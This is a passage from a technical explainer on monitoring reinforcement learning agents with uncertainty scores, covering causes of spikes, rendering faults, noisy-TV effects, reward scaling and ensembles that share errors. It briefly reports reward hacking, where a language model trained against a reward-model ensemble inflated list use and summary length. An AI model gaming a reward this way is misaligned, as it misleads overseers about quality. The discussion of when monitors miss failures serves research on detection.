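*Some Supervision Required* (2022) reports a similar effect in a DQN, a value-learning agent. Its experiments tracked epistemic uncertainty through training on four small control tasks, over 150 runs with varying settings. In the two tasks with sparse reward, uncertainty spiked when the agent discovered a crucial checkpoint. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the spike came when the agent first reached the top. The plots show one average per episode, so they show when in training uncertainty spiked, but not at which step of an episode. On CartPole, uncertainty started low, when the agent had learned least, then rose and fell. Low uncertainty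 in a barely trained agent is therefore no evidence that it is in a familiar state.

A spike of this kind shows when the agent first encounters a change, which may be much later than the change itself. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) study sudden, permanent changes to what an agent observes or to how its environment responds, such as lava appearing in a simple grid world or cars becoming invisible in the road-crossing game Freeway. They note that an agent may have to take several actions before such a change shows. If the platform game's ice field lies at step 200, for instance, the trace is flat until then, even though the ice was there from the start.

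### Mistakes that the agent seldom makes

A well-trained agent makes few mistakes, so it has little experience of what follows them. This is probably why lost lives in Montezuma's Revenge cause spikes in uncertainty. The game and its graphics have not changed, but the agent has reached a position that it normally avoids.

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, recorded such a case in a driving simulator. Their agent approaches an intersection at 10 metres per second, with up to four other cars on the crossing road. Four times a second it decides whether to go first, give way or follow one of the other cars. It earns 1 point for reaching the far side and loses 1 for a collision, with small deductions for jerky driving.

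The agent estimates the value of each action with an ensemble of ten networks with randomized priors. Its uncertainty score is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. If the estimates for an action average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.032, the score is 0.04. After about a million training steps, the chosen action typically had a score of 0.04, and 99 percent of the scores were below 0.15. The researchers set the limit for a trusted action at 0.2.

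In one test episode, with traffic like that used in training, the agent brakes too late to avoid hitting another car. The uncertainty score rises markedly before the collision, while the agent is still choosing the wrong actions. The agent avoids this collision when a rule makes the car brake at high uncertainty.

Hoel and colleagues explain that training had not removed this uncertainty because the trainable part of each network learns to offset the fixed random part only in states that come up often enough in training. In rare states, the random parts still make the networks' estimates differ. The estimates also differ because each network has its own memory, and each new experience enters a given memory with probability one half. An event that happened once therefore reaches about five of the ten networks, and the others never train on it.

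The timing of the spike depends partly on what the monitor scores. The ensemble scores a state and an action together, so it can react on the step when the agent chooses an action that is unusual for that state. RND scores only the observation, so it cannot react until the consequences are visible. Suppose the agent in the platform game jumps one step too late at the edge of a pit. On that step, the picture shows an agent standing near a pit, as thousands of training pictures do. The RND score rises a few steps later, when the agent has dropped below the rim and has no useful action left.

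Rare mistakes and unfamiliar states can look alike in a trace. Hoel and colleagues also tested the agent with a car approaching at 20 metres per second, when the set speeds in training had ranged from 8 to 12. The agent expected to cross first. As it neared the last point at which it could still brake, the score passed 0.2 for every available action. In both examples the score rises shortly before a collision because the agent lacked relevant experience. It had little experience of the situation it mishandled in ordinary traffic, and none of such a fast car. The difference matters mostly for the repair, since developers could respond to the late braking with more practice in near-collisions and to the fast car by adding higher speeds to the simulator.

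### Faults in the picture

A rendering fault is an error in drawing the picture. The game program still has the right positions and rules, but the agent receives an image that doesn't match them. *Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Detect Rendered Glitches in Video Games* (2024) points out that such faults can enter at several stages of development, for example when developers update the database of graphical assets, and that testers might overlook many of them because they lack a systematic procedure.

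There seems to be no published trace of an agent's epistemic uncertainty during a rendering fault. The closest test uses a different score. Wilkins, Watkins and Stathis (2020), in *A Metric Learning Approach to Anomaly Detection in Video Games*, added artificial faults to recordings of seven Atari games. They trained a network to turn each frame into a list of numbers, so that consecutive frames get similar lists and frames from different moments get dissimilar ones. For a frame x, the next frame x⁺ and a frame x⁻ from another moment, the training loss is

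max(d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + 0.2, 0)

where d is the distance between two lists. The loss is zero once the other frame is at least 0.2 farther away than the next frame. The fault score is the distance between each frame and the one after it.

| Fault | AUROC across the seven games |
| --- | --- |
| Flickering | 0.9997 to 1.000 |
| Split screen | 0.967 to 0.995 |
| Freeze followed by a jump ahead | 0.938 to 0.999 |
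| Visual artefacts | 0.854 to 0.991 |
| Plain freeze | 0.0001 to 0.018 |

The last row is less of a failure than it looks, because an alarm for unusually low distances would catch nearly all of these freezes, at least in games where the picture almost always changes. A frozen frame is identical to the one before it, so its score is exactly 0, lower than almost every normal score. RND would probably miss the freezes, because it scores each picture by itself and a frozen picture of a familiar scene is still familiar.

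Selby and Staley (2022), in *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, tested RND on an agent trained to play Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. The agent had learned the game on a black background. They then changed the background to six shades of grey, from 15 to 90 on a scale where black is 0, and kept the rules the same. This resembles a rendering fault that lasts the whole episode, so it should raise the overall level of the RND score instead of causing a spike.

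Unlike the original RND, their monitor takes as input the image features that the policy's network has learned, because the researchers wanted to detect changes that affect the agent's behaviour. To get its score, it also averages the differences between the two networks' outputs without squaring them, so positive and negative errors can cancel out.

Selby and Staley report that plain RND's scores separated the backgrounds only when the change was severe. Over 100 episodes on each background, the average scores for the darker greys overlapped with those for black. They suspect that the predictor copied the fixed network too well on pictures close to the training ones. They therefore replaced each output p of the fixed network with sin(βp), which makes the outputs change faster as the picture changes and so makes them harder to extrapolate. They tried eight values of β from 1 to 10, and β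 = 3 separated the backgrounds best.

The score was still noisy from step to step, so they smoothed it with a Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate of the episode's average at every step. They had also measured how much this average varies over 250 normal episodes. From the two they calculate

d = 2 × [1 − Φ(z)]

where z is the number of standard deviations between the estimate and the normal average, and Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The result is the share of normal episodes that should deviate at least as much. In one example at grey level 15, d fell to 0.005 at about step 50, which corresponds to z ≈ 2.8.

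This shows that a modified RND score can detect a change of background early in an episode. It is weaker evidence that the monitor would detect an unexpected fault, because the researchers chose β using the same backgrounds they tested on, a limitation they acknowledge. They also define every out-of-distribution state as unsafe and do not report whether the agent played worse on the grey background.

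Changing an environment's appearance sometimes ruins an agent's behaviour and sometimes has no effect. For the bachelor's thesis *Out of Distribution Detection in a DQN using Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Sharma trained agents to shoot a monster in a room in the game Doom, then replaced the wall and floor textures and the monster's appearance. The task stayed the same, but the average reward fell from −12 to −202 for an agent with dropout and from 6 to −146 for one with an ensemble. In its failed episodes, the dropout agent moved away from the monster and fired at nothing, while the ensemble agent stood still.

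*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) studied robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It found that mild image noise raised uncertainty scores with no observed loss of success. Across all the changes it tested, those that were easier to detect also tended to do more harm, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. An uncertainty spike caused by a faulty image is therefore some evidence of trouble, but a developer still has to check whether the agent's actions changed.

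### A constructed trace

The following episode of the platform game and its numbers are invented to illustrate the three causes. The RND score is given as a multiple of its usual level. The value spread is the standard deviation of five value estimates.

| Steps | In the picture | In the game program | RND score | Value spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–139 | Grass and stone | Grass and stone | 1 | 0.14 |
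| 140–142 | Bright pink ground | Grass | 9 | 1.9 |
| 143–199 | Grass and stone | Grass and stone | 1 | 0.14 |
| 200–260 | Ice | Ice | 6 | 2.3 |
| 261–309 | Grass and stone | Grass and stone | 1 | 0.14 |
| 310–311 | Agent jumps one step late | The same | 1 | 0.2 |
| 312–315 | Agent falls below the rim of a pit | The same | 4 | 1.2 |

At step 140 a texture fails to load and the game draws the grass in pink for three steps. The ground is still solid, so the agent can safely keep running. At step 200 the agent meets real ice. Both scores are high in both cases, and the RND score is higher for the harmless fault. The height of a spike is little evidence of its cause, since RND measures the predictor's error on an image and has no information about what produced the image.

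The late jump causes the smallest RND spike of the three events and is the only one that ends the episode. A person who looked only at the peak would see the agent falling into a pit and would have to go back at least two steps to find the mistake.

### Finding the cause of a spike

A developer can first replay the frames, starting well before the spike. The log should contain the exact input to the network, because a person watching the game at full resolution may not notice what is wrong with an input like the grey images of 30 by 45 pixels that Sharma's agents received. Stacking frames can also make a fault seem to last longer than it did. Selby and Staley's agent received the last four frames as one observation. With such an input, the three pink frames would affect the observations from step 140 to step 145, so the score could stay high for three steps after the picture had recovered.

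In a simulator, the next check is to compare the picture with the program's record of the scene. If the record lists grass where the picture shows pink ground, the picture is wrong. If both show ice, the picture is correct and the agent may lack experience of ice. If both show familiar objects, the agent may have put itself in an unusual position, so its recent actions are worth checking. A real robot has no such record, although a second sensor can partly replace it.

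The developer can also load the saved state, draw it again and score the new picture. If the score returns to normal, that suggests a temporary fault. A score that stays high could still come from a rendering fault, because a permanently missing texture will come out pink every time. The developer can check for this by drawing the same state with an older, trusted set of graphics. Feeding both pictures to the policy then shows whether the fault would have changed the action.

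How long the score stays high is weaker evidence. The distinction that Zollicoffer and colleagues draw between lasting changes and one-off sensor errors suggests that a short spike is a glitch and a long one is a new situation, but both can be brief and glitches can also last. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (2026), which introduces a collection of gameplay videos with labelled glitches, describes some that are brief, some that persist and some that disappear and return. A new situation, such as a patch of ice that the agent crosses in two steps, would also cause only a short spike.

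#### Comparing scores

Different estimators react to different things, so recording several narrows down the cause. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) computes a novelty score and a surprise score. For novelty, a network compresses and reconstructs the current picture, and the score is 1 minus the structural similarity between the original and the reconstruction. For surprise, an ensemble of dynamics models predicts the compressed form of the next picture, and the score is the mean squared error of that prediction. The method adds the scores into one exploration bonus. For diagnosis it is better to keep them separate, because a sum of 1.0 could come from a strange picture or from a familiar picture at an unexpected moment.

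When a beetle leaps in the platform game, the novelty score should stay low and the surprise score should rise sharply. The first pink frame should raise both scores, since the network has never reconstructed pink ground and the dynamics models did not predict it. But the first sight of ice could also raise both, so comparing the scores does not replace rendering the frame again.

Zollicoffer and colleagues use a world model, a learned simulation of the environment that keeps a summary h of the episode so far and forms a compact description z of the current scene. They place the real frame beside the model's reconstruction, and after a change the two differ radically. A person can then see which part of the picture the model got wrong. Their numerical test compares three distances, each a KL divergence from the description that uses both the history and the current picture x:

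- A is the distance to the description predicted from the history alone. This is a form of Bayesian surprise.
- B is the distance to a description that uses neither the history nor the picture.
- C is the distance to a description that uses the picture alone.

The detector flags a step when A > B − C. In a familiar state, A might be 1, B 10 and C 2. The picture alone then brings the model 8 units closer to the full description than no information does, and the step counts as normal because A is only 1. With an unfamiliar picture, A might be 5, B 10 and C 7. The detector flags this step because B − C is now 3, which is less than A. Logging A, B and C separately could help with diagnosis, because a high A means that the history did not predict the scene, while a high C means that the model cannot interpret the picture without the history.

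Estimators can also contradict each other, as they did in Sharma's experiment. With the new Doom graphics, the dropout agent's average standard deviation rose from 8.3 to 10.2, and its AUROC was 0.68. The ensemble's average standard deviation fell from 168.6 to 20.0, so it was far more uncertain about the graphics it had trained on. Sharma gives its AUROC as 0.0009 in one place and 0.09 in another, both far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The ensemble members had not finished learning the task, and their average value estimate also fell, from 84 to 9, which left less room for their estimates to differ in absolute terms. The result is poor evidence against ensembles in general, but it does show that a developer should check an estimator on known cases before relying on it to interpret an unknown one.

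#### Tracing the value estimate to the picture

Attribution methods work backwards through a network to estimate how much each part of its input raised or lowered the output. Applying them to the value estimate can show which object the agent is reacting to. Researchers used these methods on an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game where it dodges enemies and saws to reach a coin. They looked for steps where an action turned out much better or worse than the agent's value estimates predicted.

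On one step, the agent's estimated chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 percent. Attribution traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall, which the network had mistaken for a coin. On another step, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent, mainly because the network had mistaken the crouching agent itself for a saw. Both errors lasted a single step and did not change the agent's behaviour. They affected the value estimate rather than an uncertainty score, but a developer could apply the same method to each member of a value ensemble to see which object the members value differently.

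An attribution map can look convincing and still be wrong, so the researchers tested theirs by editing the network. When they removed the features that seemed to detect saws, the share of levels the agent lost to saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while its losses to enemies hardly changed. Making saws invisible to the original agent caused more losses to saws than this edit did, so the network had other ways to detect them. The method also depended on varied training. The researchers found the features much harder to interpret in an agent trained on only 100 levels.

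### Choosing episodes for a person to watch

These checks take time, and a developer with a thousand recorded episodes cannot run them on every step. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, describe a toolkit that helps to choose. It computes up to seven measures at each step, and a viewer plays back the episodes and sorts them by the average of any measure. One measure, familiarity, comes from an ensemble of K dynamics models that each predict the next state:

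familiarity = 1 − (2/K²) Σ d(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the predictions of two models, d is a distance between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over all pairs. Familiarity is 1 minus twice the average distance, so it is 1 if all the models agree and 0.4 if the average distance is 0.3. Low familiarity means high epistemic uncertainty, so a spike in uncertainty appears as a dip in familiarity.

Two of the other measures help separate the causes of a strange step. "Stochasticity" estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and "incongruity" is the reward prediction error, a measure of surprise. For each measure, the toolkit can flag steps with values far outside the usual range, based on the spread of the middle half of the data.

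Sequeira and Gervasio tested the toolkit on three agents, with 1,000 episodes each. They could measure familiarity only for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, because only that agent had learned an ensemble of dynamics models. Its average familiarity was close to 1, as one would expect from a well-trained agent in its usual environment. Their worked example of a flagged step instead uses an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, and it measures confidence, which in this toolkit reflects how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible actions. In one battle, the agent's confidence in its orders to its aircraft dropped suddenly at about step 85. The replay showed that the aircraft had turned away from their main target while the ground troops began to fight enemy soldiers. This example shows how flagging and replay work together, but not whether dips in familiarity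 find useful episodes. The 2023 work included no user study.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested what people learn from selected clips. They trained several agents with different strengths and weaknesses on a video game and showed people short video summaries of each one. Summaries built from frequently and infrequently visited states helped viewers judge an agent's general ability correctly. Summaries with only good or only bad moments could mislead them. A developer who watches only spikes risks the same error, because most of the clips will show the agent in difficulty. Reviewing some ordinary steps as well gives a fairer picture of the agent and a chance to find mistakes that caused no spike.

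## Spikes that do not come from unfamiliarity

An operator who sees the score jump could be wrong to infer any of three things: that the agent lacks experience of its situation, that it will therefore probably choose a bad action, and that the action will do harm. If each inference held in 80 percent of the cases where the previous one held, only about half of all spikes (0.8³ = 0.51) would lead to harm by this route. The 80 percent is invented, and the real figure depends on what else can raise the score.

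### Four sources of prediction error

Burda and colleagues list four sources of error in a learned prediction. The examples below assume a dynamics model that predicts the next picture in the platform game from the current one.

| Source of error | Example | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little data | The first steps on ice | More steps on ice |
| Chance | A beetle takes one of two branches | Nothing, while the agent sees only pixels |
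| A model that lacks information or capacity | One still picture does not show whether the agent is rising or falling | The previous picture as an extra input, or a larger network |
| Incomplete optimisation | The data include ice, but training stopped before the network had fitted it | Longer or better training |

Only the ice in the top row is unfamiliar. The model that sees one still picture would make large errors on every jump even after training on a million jumps, so an operator who responded by collecting more would waste the effort.

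Incomplete optimisation is harder to classify. Stachowicz and Levine (2024), in *RACER*, trained a small off-road car by reinforcement learning and counted data that the networks had not yet fitted as a source of epistemic uncertainty. This is reasonable during training because the uncertainty shrinks as training continues. In a frozen agent the uncertainty remains, so the score can be permanently high in states that the agent visited many times.

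RND is designed to avoid the effects of chance and model limits, because its copying task is deterministic and its predictor network can represent the target. But randomness in the pictures can still affect RND.

### The noisy television

In a thought experiment called the noisy-TV problem, an agent that is rewarded for its dynamics model's prediction errors comes across a television showing static. The model can never predict the next frame, so the agent keeps earning rewards and keeps watching. If a monitor used the same error as its score, the score would stay high for as long as the screen was in view. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes noise that is simply present from noise that the agent switches on, as if with a remote control.

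Ensembles and RND ought to cope with this static. The members of an ensemble should all learn to predict its average, and so agree, while RND does not predict the next frame at all. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) tested both, first in MiniGrid, a simple grid world with four or six rooms, where one otherwise useless action replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. Agents rewarded for ensemble disagreement explored well with and without the noise, but RND agents explored well only without it.

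They then added an action to Mario and Space Invaders that replaced the game picture with random photographs, and this time both methods failed. In Mario, the ensembles did considerably worse still when random pixels replaced the photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suspect that both methods break down when the source of noise can produce very many new states. This makes sense for RND, since each random picture is new to the predictor, although the agent gains nothing useful by learning it.

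Noise of this kind also occurs in ordinary games. In Bank Heist, the banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves the maze and returns. An agent rewarded for prediction error learned to drive in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a random number to the state in one room of a four-room maze. An RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in that room as SGCRL did, an agent that learns to reach a given goal.

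The experiments show that random noise can keep these scores high long after an agent has seen plenty of it. But the agents sought out the noise because they were rewarded for it. A deployed agent has no such incentive, so the experiments don't measure how often a monitor would raise a false alarm.

### Subtracting the noise

The remedy that Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose is a network that predicts both the next state and its variance. The score is then

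‖s − μ̂‖² − η × (sum of the predicted variances)

where s is the actual next state, μ̂ is the predicted one, and η sets how much to subtract. If the network has learned that a transition is noisy, the two terms should roughly cancel. Agents rewarded with this score kept exploring in MiniGrid, Mario and Space Invaders despite the noise.

The terms cancel only on average, which is a problem for a monitor because it tracks individual steps. If a beetle stays put on 99 percent of steps and leaps 10 units on the rest, the best prediction of its movement is 0.1 units, with a variance of 0.99. With η = 1, the score is the squared error minus the variance, which is 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98 on an ordinary step and 98.01 − 0.99 = 97.02 on a leap. The average is exactly zero, so the score gives an exploring agent no reason to seek out the beetle. But the monitor still shows a spike of 97 at every leap, even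 though the agent has nothing left to learn about the leaps.

The remedy is also sensitive to a setting in the training loss. For one number in the state, the loss is

e²/σ² + κ log σ²

where e² is the squared error, σ² is the predicted variance, and κ is a weight that discourages large variances. On average the loss is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error divided by κ. In theory, then, κ = 1 gives the actual noise and κ = 0.1 gives ten times as much. In MiniGrid, an early version of the agent with κ = 0.1 found 92 new states with the noise and 100 without it. With κ = 1 it found 5 and 85. Mavor-Parker and colleagues chose the low weight because MiniGrid's sparse observations made the network reluctant to predict variance. A monitor that subtracts too much could hide real errors in noisy places, and they acknowledge that the variance estimates may be unreliable on unfamiliar data,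 where a monitor needs them most.

Hou and colleagues still considered the noisy-TV problem open in 2025. They object that variance prediction needs massive amounts of data before it filters out noise, and they reward learning progress instead. Their score is the expected logarithm of the model's error before its latest update minus the logarithm of its error now. If the error on ice falls from 20 to 10, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the error on static stays at 50, the score is 0. In their tests on a 3D maze and Atari games, rewarding learning progress led to more exploration and higher rewards than the methods they compared it with. But a frozen model makes no learning progress, so a monitor could use this score only if it kept training a separate copy of the model.

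### The size of the rewards

The spread of a value ensemble is measured in points, so it depends on the scale of the rewards. On familiar grass in the platform game, the value estimates have a mean of 8 and a spread of 0.14. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten and retrains the networks to match, the mean becomes 80 and the spread 1.4. The grass is as familiar as before, but an alarm with a threshold of 1 would now go off at every step.

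Dividing the spread by the mean solves this problem, since 0.14/8 and 1.4/80 are both about 0.018, but it creates another when the mean is near zero. If the game's timer is about to run out and the agent can expect only 0.1 more points, the same spread of 0.14 gives a score of 1.4, well above the 2.28/6 = 0.38 for the first sight of ice. The monitor must also divide by the absolute value of the mean, because a negative mean would otherwise give a negative score, which could never cross the threshold.

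How much this matters depends on the task. In the intersection experiments of Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, the reward for crossing and the penalty for a collision are equal in size, so the mean is close to zero when the two outcomes are about equally likely. A spread of 0.032 gives a typical score of 0.04 when the mean is 0.8, but a score of 0.32 when the mean is 0.1, which is above their limit of 0.2. Braking might well be right in that case, but because the networks' estimates agree that a collision is likely, not because the agent lacks experience.

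The mean is less likely to approach zero in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020), where the agent drives a truck on a simulated highway. The agent earns up to 1 point per second for speed and loses 10 for a collision. With a discount factor of 0.99, driving at full speed forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The researchers also left the last step of each collision-free episode out of the training data, to train the networks as if the drive never ended. As a side effect, the mean does not sink toward zero as an episode ends.

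The ensemble uses randomized priors and multiplies the output of each fixed random network by 50. If a developer increased the rewards tenfold but kept this factor at 50, the values would grow but the random part would not. The spread divided by the mean would then probably fall in unfamiliar states, and the old threshold might miss those states.

RND has a similar problem with scale. Burda and colleagues found that the size of its error varies greatly between environments and over time, so they divide it by a running estimate of how much the agent's total exploration reward varies. A monitor should freeze that estimate after training, because otherwise the same picture could get a different score an hour later.

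### Doubt about later states

A value estimate covers everything the agent expects to collect from now on, so doubt about a distant state also makes the present estimate uncertain. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) describes this with a recursion like the one that relates the value of a state to the value of the next. In simplified form it is

U(s) = u(s) + λ² × (average of U over the possible next states)

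where U is the variance of the value estimate, u is the part that arises at the current step, and λ is the discount factor. The factor is squared because multiplying a quantity by λ multiplies its variance by λ². *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) proves, under two assumptions, that the variance that comes from not knowing the environment's dynamics obeys an equation of this type. It also proves that an alternative choice of u gives a result at least as large, so a monitor that used the alternative could overstate the uncertainty.

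Suppose a signpost in the platform game stands 50 steps before a cave that the agent entered only a few times in training. The variance of the value estimates at the cave is 5.2. With λ = 0.99, the variance at the signpost is 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 5.2, or about 1.9, which gives a spread of 1.4. This is ten times the usual spread on grass, even though the agent has passed through the area around the signpost thousands of times and knows the path to the cave well.

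The disagreement can travel back like this only if each network learns from its own estimate of the next state. If all the networks learned from one shared estimate, they would tend to agree at the signpost even if they disagreed strongly in the cave. The RND score would rise only at the cave, because it depends on the current picture alone. So when the value spread is high but the RND score is normal, a developer should check what lies ahead as well as the step where the spread rose.

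Random outcomes can also raise the uncertainty measured at earlier steps. The measure in *Some Supervision Required* adds up discounted uncertainty over future steps. In principle, the uncertainty at each step is the square of the average prediction error. Computing that average requires many outcomes from the same state and action, and the agent usually has only one, so in practice the method squares the error of single outcomes. Suppose a chest contains 0 or 10 points with equal chance and the agent correctly values it at 5. The errors are +5 and −5, so their average is 0 and the true epistemic uncertainty is 0. But each squared error is 25, so the method would give 25. *Some Supervision Required* acknowledges that its estimates are inflated. Part of a spike in this measure may therefore reflect a gamble many steps away whose odds the agent already knows.

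### Uncertain agents that act well

Even when a spike does come from ignorance, the agent may know what to do. Suppose the agent reaches a new kind of level and its five networks disagree about how many points the level holds:

| Action | Five value estimates | Mean | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jump | 14, 9, 12, 15, 10 | 12 | 2.28 |
| Run right | 6, 1, 4, 7, 2 | 4 | 2.28 |
| Jump minus run right | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0 |

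The networks' value estimates for each action vary as much as they did at the first sight of ice, but every network scores jumping 8 points above running, so they disagree only about the overall level of the values. A monitor could detect this by measuring how much the difference in value between the two best actions varies across the networks, or by checking whether several policies pick the same action. The rule in the highway study does neither. It rejects every action whose own uncertainty exceeds the limit and makes the truck brake hard if no action is left, even if the ten networks agree on which action is best.

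The maze with the noisy room is a milder example. The RND agent was drawn to the room, but the noise reduced its success rate by only about 11 percent, compared with 8 percent for SGCRL.

A bad action may also be harmless. If the new level is an empty corridor with no pits or enemies, an agent that runs the wrong way loses only a few seconds. On the simulated highway, starting an unnecessary lane change incurs a penalty of 1 point, a tenth of the penalty for a collision, and on an empty road it endangers nobody. To judge the danger, an operator has to know what the available actions can do in the current situation. The uncertainty score doesn't include that information, so a moderate spike beside a pit may deserve more attention than a tall one in the corridor.

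### Spikes during training

While an agent is still learning, the uncertainty score can rise because the agent has improved, as with the spikes at a first success in *Some Supervision Required*. In LunarLander, uncertainty rose as the agent explored new states. But in one CartPole run, the spike coincided with a collapse in performance. A developer therefore has to compare the uncertainty curve with the reward curve to tell whether a spike marks a discovery or a collapse.

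Training also changes the network that computes the score, so the same picture can get 1 today and 3 tomorrow. A developer can check for this by keeping a fixed set of old observations and scoring them again after each update. If their scores rise too, the network has changed. In a frozen ensemble or RND monitor, the same input always gives the same score, so a spike must come from a change in the input. (Dropout sampling is an exception, because it switches off units at random.)

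Treating uncertainty as danger may still be sensible during training. Stachowicz and Levine argue that epistemic uncertainty contributes more than chance to catastrophic failures then, because the robot has not yet learned which actions lead to a crash. Their car learns from the average of its worst predicted outcomes, estimated by an ensemble, and raises its limits on speed and steering only when the ensemble predicts with high confidence that this is safe. It had fewer than half as many failures during training and ended up more than 10 percent faster. The method penalizes risk from both chance and epistemic uncertainty, so the result does not show how much the epistemic part contributed. But it suggests that caution can help even if many individual spikes are harmless.

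### Surprise over many observations

Wang and colleagues argue that surprise measured at a single step fluctuates without a clear meaning. They tested this on a function that returns the remainder when x is divided by 10. A model saw 100 examples with x between 0 and 30, then received new ones with x between 30 and 100. Its Shannon and Bayesian surprise varied erratically, with spikes that Wang and colleagues say "lack clear interpretability".

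Their alternative, Mutual Information Surprise, asks whether a batch of new observations has changed how well the inputs determine the outputs. The mutual information between input and output is the amount by which knowing the input reduces the uncertainty about the output. The new measure is the estimate from n old and m new observations together, minus the estimate from the n old ones alone. If the true mutual information is unchanged, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the difference lies within

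log[(n + m)/n] ± √[2m log(2/ρ)] × log(n + m)/(n + m)

With 1,000 old observations, 20 new ones and ρ = 0.1, the limits are about −0.05 and 0.09. A result above the upper limit suggests that the system has learned something or that noise has decreased, while one below the lower limit suggests more noise, a changed process or repetitive data. In the test with the remainders, the measure stayed within its limits during ordinary exploration and fell below them when random digits replaced the outputs. Using it to choose measurements for a simulated pollution map reduced the average error by 24 to 76 percent, depending on the sampling strategy.

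The criticism of single-step surprise is less convincing for a monitor than for a system that collects data. In the remainder test, the new inputs lay outside the range the model had seen, so some of the spikes may have correctly indicated unfamiliarity. Others probably occurred because the model could not fit the function well, since the model was smooth and the remainder drops abruptly from 9 to 0 at every multiple of ten.

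Mutual Information Surprise can also raise alarms in harmless situations. It fell below its lower limit when the system observed the same correct example a hundred times, and a car waiting at a red light would produce similar data. By design, it never reacts to a single observation, which could be either informative or wrong, so a leaping beetle could end the episode before the measure had enough data to respond.

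## Failures that leave uncertainty low

A flat trace is evidence of safety only to the extent that dangerous episodes would have raised the score. If one episode in a hundred ends in an accident, and the monitor spikes in half of the accidents and a tenth of the safe episodes, a flat trace lowers the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.891), or about 0.56 percent. These rates are invented, and the real share of accidents without a spike depends on what causes the accidents.

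### Errors that all the networks share

When a graphics fault drew a pit as solid ground, the five value networks agreed on an estimate that was 13 points too high. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the algebra behind such cases. They derived it for language models that judge the quality of answers, but it holds for value networks too. Write the error of network j as c + uⱼ, where c is the part that all J networks share and uⱼ is the network's own part. If these parts are independent and average zero, then

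error variance of the ensemble average = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = [(J − 1) / J] × Var(u)

Disagreement here is the square of the spread. The shared part c is missing from the second formula because it moves all the estimates together. With five networks and invented variances:

| Ensemble | Var(c) | Var(u) | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
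| Separate errors | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Mostly shared errors | 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 4.01 |

The second ensemble has a hundredth of the first's disagreement but four times its error variance. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no other formula could recover the shared part of the error from the networks' estimates alone. If the true value were lower by some amount and every network's error were higher by the same amount, the estimates would be the same.

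Networks trained on the same data often share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. For each task and model size, the researchers pretrained five networks with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. When a language model was then trained to score well with an ensemble of five, the share of its answers that contained lists rose to about 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. On a summarization task, the summaries doubled in length. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements.

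Training in that experiment searched for answers that the reward models overrated. Reinforcement learning does something similar, because a policy that follows value estimates tends to go to states that the value networks overrate together.

Architecture can also keep an ensemble's disagreement low. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) put networks into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and measured the disagreement between the averages. As the groups grew, disagreement shrank and became worse at distinguishing pictures of house numbers from the kinds of photographs used in training, as measured by AUROC. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so it would not have fallen if all the scores had shrunk in proportion. Wide networks showed a similar pattern, perhaps because one wide network behaves like an average of many small ones. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture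 Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of networks that process graphs of connected points, and found that the members computed nearly the same function despite having different weights. They still agreed when the inputs shifted away from the training data and the errors grew.

Value networks can also share their training targets. The target for a state is the reward received plus the discounted value estimate of the next state. Many algorithms compute a single cautious target, such as the average of the networks' estimates minus their standard deviation, and train every network on it. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) compared this with letting each network use its own estimate, in agents that learn from a fixed dataset. They proved that, for infinitely wide networks, separate targets always give a cautious result. With a shared target,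 the algorithm computes the spread and then carries it back to earlier states with weights that can be negative, so the penalty for uncertainty can turn into a bonus. This happened in 221 of 1,000 simulated toy problems. In maze tasks with a simulated walking robot, agents with shared targets failed completely, while those with separate targets beat the best earlier results.

These experiments measured reward, not fault detection. A shared target probably matters for a monitor mainly because it removes the early warning that the value spread gave at the signpost before the cave.

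### New inputs with familiar features

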